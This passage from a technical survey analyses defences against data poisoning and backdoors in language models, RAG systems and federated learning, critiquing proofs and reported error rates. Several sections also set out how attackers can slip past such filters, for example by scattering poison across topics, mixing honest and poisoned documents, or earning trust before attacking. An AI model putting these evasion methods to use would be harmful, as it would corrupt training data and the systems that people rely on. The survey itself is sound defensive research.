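A gap of 1,500σ would also make the spectral filter unnecessary. If benign representations have 1,000 numbers, each with standard deviation σ, a typical one is about 32σ from the benign mean. Poison centred 1,500σ away would be almost 50 times as far out, and the simple distance score would catch it. The spectral filter is useful when the gap is smaller. At 11σ, a typical poisoned item is only about 6% farther from the benign mean than a typical benign one, because the gap is small compared with the combined variation in the other 999 directions. The spectral filter can still detect the group by finding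 the one direction along which the poisoned items all lie on the same side.

### Filtering one class or cluster at a time

Running the filter on each class separately reduces the required gap. For 250 poisoned images in one CIFAR-10 class, the gap falls from 35σ to 11σ, because their share of the filtered data rises from 0.5% to about 5%. The benign variance σ² is probably smaller too, because images of frogs differ less from each other than from images of trucks.

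Tran and colleagues tested how much the second effect matters by merging cats and dogs into one class, "pets". In 16 attacks involving the merged class, the filter left at most six poisoned images, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 0.3% or less. Moderately varied classes are therefore not a problem, at least when the model has learned the trigger well.

Web text has no class labels, but a developer could group documents by topic. If all 250 poisoned documents fell into one cluster of 25,000, they would be 1% of it, and the required gap would drop from about 1,500σ to 24σ. But the developer would have to filter every cluster. 100 million documents would form 4,000 clusters of this size, and discarding 375 documents from each would remove 1.5 million, nearly all of them benign.

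Clustering helps only if the poisoned documents are grouped together. An attacker who writes them on 100 different topics would put two or three in each cluster, where they would again be about one in 10,000 documents. This would be easy, because a trigger phrase can appear in documents on any topic.

### Poison outside the main direction

Even a large poisoned group may not lie along a single direction. For instance, a backdoor in computer code can use a trigger that changes from one program to the next. For such cases, *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) describes a version of the filter that scores items along several of the directions with the most variance.

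The number of directions can decide whether the filter works. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) tested 28 settings against nine attacks on models that process code, varying the number of directions, the model that computed the representations and the share of data discarded. The usual settings were not the best in two-thirds of the attacks. In one attack with 5% poisoned data, the backdoor still worked every time after filtering with the usual settings, but only 4.29% of the time with better ones.

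A developer can't easily find those better settings, because measuring the backdoor's success rate requires knowing the trigger. Le and colleagues also found that the share of poison removed poorly predicted whether the backdoor survived retraining, which fits the idea of a harmful dose.

*Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (2019) uses several directions more systematically. If benign data has a variance of at most 1 in every direction, outliers must cause any variance far above 1. The method scores each item by adding up its squared distances from the mean along each direction, giving more weight to directions with higher variance. Adjusting one parameter moves the score between ordinary distance from the mean, which weights all directions equally, and the original spectral score, which uses only the direction with the highest variance.

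Neither approach is enough if benign items vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose benign reviews have a standard deviation of 100 in length and 1 in tone. Another 5% of the dataset is poisoned reviews, which have average length but a tone 20 units from normal. The poison raises the variance in tone from 1 to about 20, but the variance in length is nearly 10,000, so the spectral filter scores reviews by length. Because the poisoned reviews have average length, the filter keeps them all and discards only benign ones.

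*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) deals with this by rescaling the data first. It uses a robust method to estimate how the benign items vary, then rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction. In the example, dividing length by 100 makes tone the direction with the most variance. The estimate has to be robust because an ordinary one would include the variance that the poison added to tone, and rescaling would then remove that variance too.

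### A stronger guarantee for bell curves

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, proved a much stronger bound for this kind of filter. They assume that the benign and malicious representations both follow bell curves, and that the malicious ones vary less than the benign ones. They write α for the malicious share. If the gap, measured in benign standard deviations after rescaling, is at least

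c·√(log(1/α) + ξ),

where ξ is below 1 and limits the malicious group's variance, the filter reduces the malicious share from α to at most a constant times α³. This holds with probability 90% for large enough samples and small enough α. A larger constant c gives an even higher power than three.

By comparison, Tran and colleagues' lemma reduces the share from ε to roughly ε². At 5%, that is 0.25%, while α³ is 0.0125%, leaving out the unknown constant. The gap required for the α³ result also grows much more slowly as the poisoned share shrinks. Between a share of 5% and one in a million, √(log(1/α)) rises from 1.7 to 3.7, while √(6/ε) rises from 11 to 2,400. The improvement comes from rescaling the data and from the thin tails of a bell curve, whereas Chebyshev's inequality also covers distributions with many more extreme values.

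But the theorem needs on the order of d²/α³ items, times logarithmic factors. For representations of 32 numbers, d²/α³ is about 8 million when the poisoned share α is 5%, and 10²¹ when it is one in a million. The theorem is therefore almost no use for very rare poison, even though its gap requirement looks easy to meet. In the experiments, each item was one client's contribution to federated learning, and the server received only 50 per round.

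Those experiments also show how a good filter can fail when an attacker can try repeatedly. With 3% of clients malicious and 12,000 rounds of training on handwritten characters, the backdoor's success rate approached 100% under every existing defence tested, including SPECTRE. The defences let a little poison through each round, and the model gradually learned the backdoor. Wang and colleagues call this backdoor leakage.

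The solution trains two models. The first learns from all participants and is probably backdoored. Whenever it predicts the attacker's target class, the second model makes the final decision. The second learns only from filtered data, and its training stops before it can learn the backdoor. The server learns the filter's settings once and reuses them in later rounds.

With 15% of clients malicious, the backdoor succeeded 0.7% of the time on handwritten characters, compared with 99% with SPECTRE alone. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 1.4% and 76%. But the result depended on honest clients resembling each other. When each client had characters from different writers and sent only one average over all its data, the backdoor succeeded 57% of the time.

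### Groups that do not help each other

*Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) separates groups by whether training on one improves a model's performance on the other, rather than by distance, which may be the wrong measure. For example, training on ordinary cars doesn't help a model learn to label cars with a yellow square as cats.

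To measure this for a set S, they train a model on a random part of S and calculate its error on all of S. Then they add another set T, train on a random part of the combined data, and calculate the error on S again. T is incompatible with S if adding it doesn't reduce the error.

Jin and colleagues proved that if every part of the clean data is incompatible with every part of the poisoned data, and vice versa, the set with the lowest error on itself is either all clean or all poisoned. If several sets tie, this is true of the smallest. The error on a mixed set is a weighted average of the errors on its clean and poisoned parts. Each part would do at least as well without the other, so at least one of them, alone, has an error no higher than the mixed set's. Removing the lowest-error set and repeating the search eventually divides all the data into pure sets.

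The developer still has to work out which sets are clean, and does so by training a model on each set and having the models vote. Each model votes for every set on which its error is below 50%, and its vote is weighted by the size of its own set. Suppose there are clean sets of 40, 30 and 20 items and a poisoned set of 10. Each clean set gets at least 90 of the 100 votes, and the poisoned set gets at most 10. The vote identifies every set correctly if the attacker controls less than half of the data and models trained on clean sets do better than guessing on other clean sets but no better than guessing on poisoned ones.

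σ doesn't appear in either theorem, and neither requires a larger gap when poison is rare. The difficulty is computational, since a large dataset has too many subsets to test. The practical method starts with all the data, trains on a random part, keeps the items the model fits best and repeats this with a smaller and smaller set. It isn't guaranteed to find the best set, so the theorems don't fully cover it.

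It reduced the backdoor's success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 tests on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from about 93% to 91%. The method worked in 50 of 55 tests at the lowest dose of poison but in 36 of 55 at the highest dose, which was four times as large. Against the standard attack on CIFAR-10, it met the 1% target in 22 of 24 tests. The best of three older defences, which included the spectral filter, met the target in five.

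Incompatibility is a natural assumption for mislabelled images, but it is doubtful for text. The command-line backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted used ordinary technical prose, and training on it would probably help a model predict other technical prose. The vote could also discard some benign text, such as documents in a rare language, if a model trained on the rest of the corpus did no better than guessing on them.

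### Exact removal of Byzantine clients

Lari, Arablouei and Werner (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction via Partial Sharing*, proved that under certain conditions a filter makes no mistakes. Their filter removes whole clients rather than training items. The clients train a shared model, then each measures the model's errors on data it has set aside. The server uses the reported errors to work out how wide the model's error bars should be. A Byzantine client can report false errors to make the bars too narrow or too wide.

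Each client sends a histogram showing the share of its errors in each of H ranges. If there are K clients and B of them are Byzantine, the server adds up each client's distances to the K − B − 1 clients farthest from it. It then discards the B clients with the highest totals.

The theorem assumes that all honest histograms lie within a distance r_b of one point and all Byzantine ones within r_a of another, with a distance D between the two points. Write m for K − B − 1, which has to be greater than B. The filter removes exactly the Byzantine clients if

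m(D − r_a − r_b) > B(D + r_a + r_b) + (m − B)·2r_b.

The left side is the lowest total a Byzantine client can have, because every honest client is at least D − r_a − r_b away from it. The right side is the highest total an honest client can have, because at most B of its farthest neighbours are Byzantine and the others are honest clients no more than 2r_b away. The filter is exact with probability at least 1 − (δ + δ_a), where δ is the chance that some honest histogram lies outside its assumed radius and δ_a is the corresponding chance for Byzantine histograms.

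With 100 clients, 20 of them Byzantine, the condition becomes D > 1.68r_a + 3.68r_b. For 100 ranges, 1,000 measurements per client and δ = 5%, the proof's estimate of r_b is at least 0.80. D would then have to exceed 2.9, but two histograms can't be more than √2, or about 1.4, apart. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee at this sample size, which Lari and colleagues used in their main experiments. For a guarantee, each client would need at least 4,300 measurements, even if all the Byzantine clients sent the same histogram.

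The filter performed much better than the theorem can explain. On simulated data, it found all 20 Byzantine clients under each of three attacks, but it needed detailed histograms. When Byzantine clients added random noise to their errors on a dataset of superconducting materials, the filter missed more than five of the 20 if the histograms had 25 ranges, but almost none if they had 200. The filter always discards B clients, so it discarded an honest client for each Byzantine one it missed. Noise with a smaller variance was harder to detect, as one would expect if the two groups then overlap.

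The server also needs the value of B. Without it, a different rule, which discarded clients unusually far from the median, still removed all 20, but it also removed about one honest client on average. The theorem doesn't cover this rule.

Exact removal is more realistic for clients than for documents because a client's histogram summarises many measurements. As an honest client collects more measurements, its histogram gets closer to those of other honest clients, as long as their data is similar. A single document doesn't average many measurements in this way, and collecting more documents doesn't make any one of them more typical.

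## Scoring documents by agreement across sources

A filter can also judge a document by comparing it with documents from other sources on the same subject. If twelve hospitals give similar advice about a drug and a thirteenth gives different advice, its advice is more suspicious than it would be on its own. Wang and colleagues built a filter called SecureCollaRAG on this idea and proved an upper bound on its joint risk R. They also measured both of its error rates, so readers can compare the bound with the filter's actual performance.

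SecureCollaRAG filters the documents that a RAG system retrieves for a question, not training data. It works in six steps:

1. A server sends the question to every source, and each source returns its most relevant documents (five in the experiments).
2. The server links any two documents whose similarity is above a cut-off. The similarity is a weighted average of how close their meanings are and how close their subject categories are.
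3. A graph neural network, which combines each item's features with those of the items linked to it, gives every document a credibility C between 0 and 1. The features include the document's length, emotional tone and number of links, and the past reliability of its source.
4. If C falls in an uncertain middle range, a language model rates how badly the document violates common sense. The network then scores the document again with this rating as an extra input.
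5. The server discards documents with C below a threshold θ.
6. The server updates the reliability ϱ of each source: new ϱ = β × old ϱ + (1 − β) × average credibility of the source's latest documents.

Wang and colleagues describe the scoring as essentially a vote, in which information that most sources support is more credible. But the network is trained on documents labelled benign or poisoned, and those examples determine how it treats agreement. Agreement can also be a sign of an attack. In one of the attacks Wang and colleagues studied, the poisoned documents resembled each other more than the benign ones did, and *CleanBase* treats that kind of closeness as a reason to discard documents.

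To use the method on a training corpus, a developer would need to group pages by subject and treat each website as a source. This might work against false claims, because if one page gives the wrong boiling point for a solvent, other pages in its group probably give the right one. The method is less promising against backdoors, because clean pages don't show what should follow an attacker's secret trigger phrase and so can't contradict the poisoned ones.

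### The theorem

Wang and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the sources are malicious and that the malicious ones act independently. Let f be the network's output before the last step turns it into a credibility:

C = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

They also assume separation. With probability at least 1 − η, a random document lies on the correct side of a gap, which means f ≥ γ if it is benign and f ≤ −γ if it is malicious. (Their paper writes ε for η.) The theorem then states that for any threshold θ between e^(−γ) and 1 − e^(−γ),

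R ≤ η + (1 − η)e^(−γ).

For example, let η be 0.02 and γ be 3. Then e^(−γ) is about 0.05, the threshold can be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.95, and R is at most 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05, or about 0.069.

Keeping every document gives an R of ε, so this bound is useful only if more than 6.9% of the documents are malicious. That is plausible in a system where nearly half of the sources may be malicious, but not in a web corpus. Wang and colleagues say their goal is to limit the chance that a malicious document gets through, which is FAR rather than R. If 40% of the documents are malicious, an R of 6.9% guarantees only that FAR is at most 17%.

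### Checking the proof

The proof treats separated documents and the rest differently. A separated benign document has a credibility of at least 1 − e^(−γ), which is above θ, so the filter keeps it. A separated malicious document has a credibility of at most e^(−γ), which is below θ, so the filter discards it. The filter therefore makes no mistakes on separated documents. The others make up at most a fraction η of the total, and in the worst case the filter gets all of them wrong. So

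R ≤ (1 − η) × 0 + η × 1 = η.

In the example this is 2%, and the proof could have stopped there. Wang and colleagues then try to strengthen the result by replacing the worst-case error rate of 1 on the unseparated documents with e^(−γ). This is unjustified, because they derived e^(−γ) only for separated documents. The replacement would also give η·e^(−γ), which is 0.1% in the example, rather than the formula in the theorem. The theorem is still true, since an R of at most 2% is also at most 6.9%, but it is weaker than the bound they had already proved.

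The formula does fit the average distance between a document's credibility and its ideal value, which is 1 for a benign document and 0 for a malicious one. Wang and colleagues bound this average in a lemma. A separated document is off by at most e^(−γ) and any other by at most 1, so the average is at most η + (1 − η)e^(−γ).

The tighter bound, R ≤ η, nearly restates the assumption, because η limits how often a document is not on the correct side of the gap, and a filter with its threshold inside the gap can misclassify only those documents. The hard part is therefore showing that η is small.

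The size of γ is a poor measure of how good the filter is. If a developer multiplies the weights in the network's last layer so that every f becomes ten times as large, no f changes sign, so every decision at θ = 0.5 stays the same. But γ rises from 3 to 30, e^(−γ) drops from 5% to about 10⁻¹³, and the theorem's bound falls from 6.9% to 2%.

### Why the documents should separate

Wang and colleagues infer that trained networks separate the two classes from the training objective, which rewards a network for pulling documents within a group together and pushing the groups apart. But training may not achieve its objective. For new documents, they cite standard results on how well a trained model generalises. Those results apply when new documents come from the same distribution as the training data, and an attacker can write documents that do not.

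The proof's step from "the groups are at least γ apart" to "a flat boundary separates them" is also invalid. If benign documents form a ring with a radius of 5 and the malicious ones are all at its centre, the groups are 5 apart, but no straight line divides them. Even when such a line exists, it can be as little as γ/2 from each group, whereas the lemma gives each group a margin of γ.

The proof uses the honest majority only once, as the reason malicious documents can't dominate the representation. No step calculates η or γ from the share of malicious sources, so the bound is the same whether 1% or 49% of them are malicious. If the guarantee came from a vote, we would expect it to weaken as the malicious share approached one half, where a filter that learns from suspect data alone stops working.

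The other evidence is a plot of document features under the PoisonedRAG attack, in which the malicious documents form a tight group away from the benign ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the grouping to the attackers' shared objective, which leads a language model to write similar texts. This explanation fits poorly with the assumption that malicious sources act independently. Attackers with different aims might write documents that have little in common.

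The grouping can easily disappear, as it does under Wang and colleagues' own Adaptive Tampering Attack. The attack starts from real benign documents. A language model comes up with ways to falsify text in the documents' field, such as medicine, and the attack picks one at random for each document and uses it to change a few key words. Unlike in the PoisonedRAG plot, the malicious documents in the plot for this attack are scattered among the benign ones, which is evidence against separation.

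### The measured errors

The experiments report false positives and false negatives with benign as the positive class, which fits the target value of 1 that the lemma on average credibility error gives benign documents. A false positive is therefore a malicious document that the filter keeps, and a false negative is a benign one that it discards. These are the rates on MediNote, a collection of clinical notes, with and without the commonsense check:

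| Attack | FAR without | FAR with | FRR without | FRR with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed malicious text | 13.50% | 5.67% | 11.60% | 5.00% |
| PoisonedRAG | 6.67% | 0.25% | 10.03% | 6.86% |
| Adaptive Tampering | 19.55% | 6.38% | 11.01% | 2.98% |

The check helps most against the tampering attack, where it cuts the sum of the two rates from 30.6% to 9.4%. The sum falls because the language model adds information that the other features lack, which reduces the overlap between the classes and so lowers the minimum achievable sum. But the check only tests general plausibility, so it may miss a false claim that takes expert knowledge to recognise.

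R always lies between FAR and FRR. If fewer than half of the documents are malicious, R for the tampering attack is between 3.0% and 4.7% with the check, and between 11.0% and 15.3% without it. Since R can't exceed η, η must be at least 3% with the check and 11% without it. These experiments can't confirm or refute the theorem, because nobody measured η and γ separately, and any error rate is compatible with the theorem if η is large enough.

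The rates may also be optimistic. Wang and colleagues used the tampering attack to create the poisoned documents in their datasets and trained the network on 80% of the data, so it had already seen this kind of poison. If the same rates held for a corpus of 100 million documents with 250 poisoned ones, the filter would accept about 16 poisoned documents, too few for the gibberish backdoor, and discard about 3 million benign ones.

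With the language model DeepSeek-V3, the filter reduced the tampering attack's success rate from 32.1% to 5.7% on MediNote, but only from 65.0% to 27.1% on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Part of that 27.1% may not be due to the attack, because the measure counts every wrong answer, including those the model would have got wrong anyway and those where the filter discarded the document with the right answer.

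### Reliability over time

The second part of the theorem is that R eventually falls to at most e^(−γ). In the example, η is 2% and e^(−γ) is 5%, so this is already true in the first round. If η were 10%, the error rate would have to halve over time. Wang and colleagues argue that it would fall because the reliability scores gradually reduce the influence of malicious sources.

The lemma about reliability doesn't show this. It shows that if the average credibility of a source's documents settles at some value, the source's reliability settles at the same value. But credibility is the filter's own output, so a malicious source whose documents the filter wrongly scores at 0.9 ends up with a reliability of 0.9. Benign documents on the wrong side of the gap would also still count towards η if malicious sources were excluded. The claim can't hold in general, because f can be rescaled. Rescaling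 could give a filter that wrongly judges 10% of documents in every round a γ of 30, and its long-run R would then have to be below 10⁻¹³.

The measured reliabilities suggest that the theorem's bound is loose even where the filter works fairly well. Under the tampering attack on MediNote, benign sources averaged 0.818 and malicious ones 0.287. If these are average credibilities, as the lemma implies, the scores were off by an average of 0.182 for benign documents and 0.287 for malicious ones. The formula η + (1 − η)e^(−γ) is also an upper bound on this average error, so no values of η and γ that fit the data can bring the formula below 18%, whereas the measured R was under 5%.

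### Behaving well first

An attacker can exploit a reliability score by building up a good record. If β is 0.9 and a source with a reliability of 1 starts sending only documents with zero credibility, its reliability is still 0.53 after six rounds and 0.28 after twelve. How much this helps the attacker depends on the weight the network gives to reliability.

The attacker might not need to wait. Wang and colleagues give the starting reliability as 0.5 in one place and 1 in another. If it is 1, an attacker with a bad record can register as a new source.

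An attacker may do better by mixing good and bad documents than by switching from good to bad. A source that sends nine documents with a credibility of 0.95 for every one with 0.05 averages 0.86, which is higher than the average benign source under the tampering attack. The filter would discard a document scoring 0.05 anyway, so the good record matters most for borderline documents, where the source's reliability could change the decision.

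Other systems with reliability scores face the same problem. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025), a paper on federated learning, warns that attackers may earn trust before attacking, or raise each other's scores where participants rate one another. Younesi, Kiss and colleagues (2025) point out in *FLARE* that attackers can also alternate between honest and malicious behaviour to keep their scores acceptable.

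In an experiment in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), a fifth of the participants were malicious and began attacking in round 10. The server smoothed its reputation scores with a factor of 0.9. The attackers' scores fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, within 20 rounds of the first attacks, while honest participants' scores stayed above 0.85. Some attackers regained part of their reputation around rounds 40 to 50 by temporarily sending honest updates.

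A good record helps an attacker even more if it also determines how often the system uses a source. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that picks sources in proportion to their usefulness scores and updates both usefulness and reliability after each query. A source that has been useful therefore gets more opportunities to supply poison.

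For training data, a delay of 20 rounds could be far too long. A website with years of clean pages could publish 250 poisoned ones just before a crawl, and they would all arrive in a single round. Lowering the site's score afterwards would protect the next corpus, but a model trained on the current one would already have learned from the poisoned pages.

### When agreement favours the poison

Scoring by agreement can favour poisoned documents even when most sources are honest. In *TriShieldRAG*, Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested a score for how much of a document's wording also appears in the other documents retrieved for the same question. On three question sets, poisoned documents began to score higher than honest ones once they made up 21.4% (Natural Questions), 25.1% (HotpotQA) and 55.8% (MS MARCO) of the retrieved documents. The researchers had expected this to happen only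 once honest documents were no longer the majority.

The reason is probably that poisoned documents repeat the same false claim, while honest authors write about different things in different words. If two poisoned documents share 80% of their words with each other, and three honest ones each share 30% with the rest, the poisoned documents score much higher although they are outnumbered. But a formula that Mohanty and colleagues based on this explanation predicted crossing points of 45.9%, 41.7% and 50.8%, so shared vocabulary can't fully explain the result. A developer has to measure the crossing point for each collection.

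They also had three language models from different companies answer each question from the same five documents. These are results for Natural Questions, using poison that had passed an earlier filter:

| Poisoned documents out of five | Attack success | Agreement between models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.96 |

The models agreed most when all five documents were poisoned and almost every answer was wrong. Using models from different companies didn't make their errors independent, because they all read the same documents. The attack succeeded this often even though the experiment labelled the poisoned documents as coming from an untrusted source, which gave the defence an unrealistic advantage.

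SecureCollaRAG may avoid this reversal, since its network can learn from labelled examples to treat very similar documents as suspicious. But it might then also treat honest sources as an attack when they repeat the same official advice.

### A guarantee that does not need separation

*Byzantine-Robust Federated RAG via Aligned Calibration and Fixed-Membership Conformal Prediction* (Dubey, Guha and Huo, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds whatever the Byzantine participants report. The method scores possible answers to a question instead of filtering documents. Several nodes, such as hospitals, each search their own collection and give lower scores to more plausible answers. A central hub combines the scores and returns a set of answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, say 90%.

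The hub needs an upper limit A on the number of Byzantine nodes. With 16 nodes and A = 2, any group of at least 14 could be the set of honest nodes, which gives 137 possible groups. The hub first has every node score the same calibration questions, whose correct answers the hub already has. For each group, it averages the scores of the correct answers and sets a cut-off that about 90% of these averages don't exceed. For a new question, the hub keeps an answer if at least one group's average score for it is at or below that group's cut-off.

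The proof relies on the fact that one of the 137 groups consists of exactly the honest nodes. If the new question comes from the same source as the calibration questions, the ranking argument behind *ConformalGuard* applies to this group, so at least 90% of the time the correct answer meets the group's cut-off and the hub keeps it. Byzantine nodes can lie in both phases, coordinate and change their behaviour between calibration and the new question, but they can't alter the scores within the honest group.

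Using the same group in both phases keeps the set of answers smaller. Suppose 14 honest nodes score the correct calibration answers 0, and then score copper 0 and wood 0.1 as answers to "Which material conducts electricity?" Two Byzantine nodes report 0.8 in calibration and 0.9 for every answer. Each group's average for wood is then 0.1 above its own cut-off, so the hub drops wood. If the hub instead compared the lowest average for wood, 0.1, with the highest cut-off of any group, about 0.114, it would keep wood.

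The guarantee limits how often Byzantine nodes can make the hub lose the correct answer, but not how many wrong answers they can make it keep. When two nodes reported high scores in calibration and low ones afterwards, the hub kept all four options for every question on one medical test, which satisfied the guarantee but was useless. The scoring model was weak, and the hub would have kept about 3.5 options on average even without Byzantine nodes. In a more realistic test, with a stronger model and some nodes hijacked by malicious instructions, the hub kept 1.87 options on average, compared with 1.72 if it had known which nodes were honest.

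The limit A also has to be right. When three nodes gave false answers but A was set to two, the returned set contained the correct answer only 69% to 76% of the time.

Dubey and colleagues also tested what happens if the hub drops the two nodes that made the most mistakes on 100 test questions, as a reliability score might suggest. In 308 of 464 runs, the hub then lost answers that the honest nodes supported. This happened in all 86 runs where every node was honest and in 222 of the 230 with one hijacked node, but in none of the 148 with two. The set still contained the correct answer about 90% of the time, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy wouldn't have noticed the loss.

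The same construction could be used to filter training data. Several organisations would score a set of trusted benign documents, and the developer would keep a new document if at least one possible honest group would keep it. A benign document of the same kind as the trusted ones would then have at least a 90% chance of being kept, or another level the developer chose, regardless of what up to A organisations reported. This limits FRR but not FAR, and it protects against dishonest scorers but not against documents written to fool honest ones. Dubey and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that poison the honest nodes' own collections.

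## Limiting the damage when poisoned items look normal one by one

The theorems for the spectral filter and for SecureCollaRAG both assume a gap between malicious and benign items. Without that gap, no filter can reliably separate the two, but a filter may still limit the harm the malicious items do. This is the aim of much recent work in robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. The filter only has to remove the malicious items that together shift the result.

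### A coordinated group in 10,000 dimensions

Suppose each document is a vector of 10,000 numbers, and each number independently follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 across benign documents. A benign document then lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean, and nearly all lie between 97 and 103. An attacker who controls 1% of the documents also places its documents at a distance of 100, but all in the same direction v.

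A defender can't identify these documents by their distance from the mean. Each one is 100 standard deviations away along v, but every benign document is just as far away in its own direction. A defender who knew v could easily spot the poisoned documents by measuring distance along it.

Together, the poisoned documents move the average by 1% of 100, or one standard deviation. They also raise the variance along v from 1 to

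0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² ≈ 100,

so the defender can find v by looking for the direction in which the data varies most.

If the attacker instead scattered the poisoned documents in random directions, they would be indistinguishable from benign ones, but their effects on the average would mostly cancel out. With 10,000 poisoned documents in a million, the average would move by about 0.01 rather than 1. Diakonikolas and Kane use this contrast to explain why a filter that protects an average only needs to find the "consequential outliers".

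The same reasoning applies to less extreme attacks. If a malicious share ε of the data moves the average by δ in some direction, the malicious items must lie, on average, about δ/ε away in that direction. This adds at least about ε(δ/ε)² = δ²/ε to the variance. An attacker who controls 1% of the data and wants to add at most 0.1 to the variance can therefore move the average by only about 0.03.

Taking the median of each number separately, a common remedy for outliers, doesn't help here. If every poisoned document is 1 too high in all 10,000 numbers, it still lies 100 from the mean. Each median is off by about 0.013, and over 10,000 numbers these errors combine into a distance of 1.27, which is worse than the plain average. A median that checks every possible direction would work, but nobody has an efficient way to compute it for long vectors.

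### Stability

The variance test is only useful if benign data can't set it off. Diakonikolas and Kane express this requirement as a condition called stability. Rescale the data so that the benign variance is 1 in every direction, and let μ be the true mean. A set of benign items is (ε, δ)-stable if, whichever items one removes, up to a share ε, the rest satisfy both of these conditions in every direction v of length 1:

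|average of v·(x − μ)| ≤ δ,

|average of (v·(x − μ))² − 1| ≤ δ²/ε.

Stability means that no small group of benign items has much influence on the average or the variance. For a bell curve with ε = 1%, removing the highest 1% of values lowers the average by 0.027 standard deviations, and removing the 1% farthest from the centre lowers the variance by about 7.5%. A large sample from a bell curve is therefore stable with δ at about 0.03, for which δ²/ε is 9%.

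Web text may not be stable. Suppose 0.5% of benign documents are in a rare language and lie 50 standard deviations from the mean in the same direction, with the mean and standard deviation computed from the other documents. They would account for over 90% of the benign documents' variance in that direction. A filter calibrated to the variance of the other documents would treat the rare-language documents as an attack.

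If the benign data is stable, the developer can check that the dataset's average is close to the true mean without knowing which items are malicious. Diakonikolas and Kane proved that if the variance of the whole dataset, including the poison, is at most 1 + λ in every direction, then its average differs from the true mean by at most a constant times δ + √(ελ), where ε is the fraction of poisoned items and a smaller δ means more stable benign data.

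### The randomised filter

When the variance is too high, the filter discards items until it isn't:

1. Compute the average of the remaining items and the direction v in which they vary most.
2. If the variance along v is at most 1 + λ, stop. The tolerance λ is of order δ²/ε.
3. Otherwise, score each item by its squared distance from the average along v. Keep the scores of the highest-scoring items, up to a share ε of the data, and set all other scores to zero.
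4. Draw a random number between zero and the highest score, discard every item that scores at least that much, and go back to step 1.

In the example with 10,000 dimensions, the poisoned documents lie 99 units from the shifted average along v, so each scores about 9,800. Benign documents rarely score above 30. The poisoned documents are the entire top 1% and all have the same score, so the first round discards all of them and no benign ones. The variance then returns to about 1 and the filter stops.

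The random threshold helps when some benign items are more extreme than the poison. Suppose one benign item scores 100 and four malicious items score 50 each. A filter that discards only the top scorer discards the benign item and removes no poison. A random threshold between 0 and 100 also discards the benign item, but half the time it discards all four malicious ones too, so on average it removes two malicious items for each benign one.

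Diakonikolas and Kane proved that if the benign data is stable and the variance along v is well above the tolerance, the malicious items account for at least half of the total score. Stability limits how much even the most extreme benign items can add to the variance, so the excess must come from the malicious items.

*Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (Rohatgi and Syrgkanis, 2021) gives a simpler version of the filter that uses every item's score and stops discarding items once the variance along v is at most 24 times a known limit on the benign variance. An attacker who controls 1% of the data could place documents 48 standard deviations out along v and move the average by almost half a standard deviation, and this filter would discard nothing.

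### Why most benign items survive

Step 4 discards each item with a probability equal to its score divided by the highest score. The expected number of malicious items discarded is therefore their total score divided by the highest score, and the same holds for benign items. Since malicious items account for at least half of the total score, each round is expected to discard at least as many malicious items as benign ones.

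To turn this into a guarantee for the whole process, let D be the number of original benign items missing plus the number of malicious items still present. Under strong contamination, the attacker has replaced εn of the n benign items with malicious ones, so D starts at 2εn. Discarding a benign item raises D by one, and discarding a malicious item lowers it by one. D therefore never increases in expectation, which makes it a supermartingale.

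Now follow the process until D first exceeds 6εn, or until the filter stops if that never happens. D can't be negative. If the chance of exceeding 6εn were more than 1/3, the expected value of D at that point would be more than

1/3 × 6εn = 2εn,

which is impossible, because D started at 2εn and doesn't increase in expectation. So with probability at least 2/3, D never exceeds 6εn, and the surviving benign items never fall below a share of 1 − 6ε. The claim about scores needs most of the benign items to be present, but the proof only uses it while D is at most 6εn, when they are.

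If ε is 1%, at least 94% of the original benign items remain. If the attacker can only add items, D starts at εn, and the same argument shows that the filter discards at most three benign items for every malicious item in the dataset. Neither result limits FAR, because the filter may stop with every malicious item still in the data if those items don't raise the variance much.

Diakonikolas and Kane describe two ways to reduce the one-in-three chance of failure. Discarding each item independently, with the same probability as under the random threshold, makes the chance of failure shrink exponentially as εn grows. Reducing the weight of suspicious items instead of discarding them removes the chance of failure, but it can take many more rounds. On real datasets, the random threshold usually needs only a few rounds.

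### How accurate the average can be

When the filter stops, the error of the average is of order δ, which depends on what the developer can assume about benign data. These are the rates in Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, with constant factors left out:

| Assumption about benign data | Order of the error | With ε = 1% and σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ√ε | 0.10 |
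| Variance 1 in every direction, bounded fourth moments | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 |
| Variance 1 in every direction, tails no heavier than a bell curve's | ε√(log(1/ε)) | 0.021 |

The length d of the vectors doesn't appear in these rates, but it affects how much data the filter needs. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the rate in the first row requires on the order of d/ε items, and the rate in the third requires on the order of d/ε². For d = 10,000 and ε = 1%, that is about 1 million items for the first row and 100 million for the third.

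An example shows why no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than √ε under the first assumption. Suppose 99% of the items are 0 and 1% are 10. If an attacker added the 1%, the true mean is 0. If all the items are benign, the true mean is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99, which the assumption allows. The data is the same in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.05 in one of them. For other values of ε, if the unusual items are at σ/√ε, the two possible means are σ√ε apart.

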